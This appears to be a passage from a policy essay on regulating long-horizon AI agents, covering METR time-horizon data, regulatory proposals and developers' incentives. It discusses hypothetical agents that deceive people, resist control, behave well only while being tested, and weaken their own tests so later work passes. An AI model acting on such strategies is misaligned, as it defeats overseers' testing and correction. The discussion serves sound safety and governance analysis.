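In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, tightly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

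Their proposal implies that market incentives won't stop developers from building these agents. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote the same year that companies were shifting their focus to general-purpose systems that act autonomously and pursue goals.

A legal limit on planning steps would not solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, because they expect the same incentive in reinforcement learning agents, many of which have no model to plan with. A law would have to address what the agent optimises, which is harder to inspect than a planner setting.

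In *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. A regulator could observe how many actions an agent takes without human approval. But that number wouldn't reveal the agent's goals, and a long sequence of harmless actions could count the same as a dangerous sequence.

### The demand for agents that finish long tasks

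OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents inside the company completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running trained models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

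The success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, so it doesn't measure ability alone. The spending is clearer evidence of demand, at least inside a leading AI company.

The nonprofit METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

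METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

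The growth trend is more certain than the exact task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times could still make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

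Real work is harder than most benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark projections with company data on the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. For comparable models, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Accepting a success rate of around 50% instead of 80% therefore extends the feasible task length at OpenAI from minutes to hours.

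*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

These results partly support Barak and Edelman. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. However, the tasks that AI can finish are getting longer, and developers have a strong incentive to keep extending them.

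### Why task length isn't lookahead

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model looks 12 hours ahead or works for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The agent can't plan every fix in advance, but it can try one, observe the result and plan again, much as a robot does with model-predictive control. A long task may therefore require many short plans rather than one long one.

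Language-model agents mainly plan in text instead of running rollouts in a learned simulator, so they have no fixed number of model steps to compare with TD-MPC's. One sentence of a plan can propose several hours of work, while a model step in robot control often covers a fraction of a second.

Writing out a plan seems to help models complete much longer tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without written reasoning. Under that condition, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. METR measured much longer horizons, though its agents also had tools and did different kinds of tasks.

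The best horizons found in control and games can't be applied directly to language-model agents. A written plan can omit details that a simulator would have to predict, so its errors don't necessarily grow in the same way. Replanning from new observations probably still helps. The distinction between how far ahead an agent plans and what its objective rewards probably still applies too, since a language model can plan one action at a time while training rewards it for the final result.

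### Whether short-term objectives will last

Developers have some commercial reasons to keep objectives short. Short tasks are easier to check and give more frequent training signals. Multi-step reward hacks can also produce work that customers don't want. A company could divide a project into small tasks, reward the agent separately for each one and let a person choose what comes next.

Short horizons would be less attractive to developers if they made the agent noticeably worse or required constant supervision. Discounting hurt the AppWorld agents even without a hard cut-off. Human review also adds delay, especially when the agent works several times faster than the reviewer. A competitor could remove some of the reviews and reward the agent for finishing the whole project.

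The most natural compromise is an objective that ends when the task does. Such an objective excludes goals beyond the task but still rewards the result the customer wants. However, the horizon gets longer as tasks do. If customers start ordering month-long projects, the agent could benefit from making its tests too easy in the first week so that its work passes them in the last week.

To prevent this, a developer would have to keep rewarding smaller parts of the project separately and accept any loss in performance. A developer has little reason to do that if its competitors don't. A rule that applied to all developers, as Cohen and colleagues propose for the most capable agents, would reduce the competitive disadvantage.
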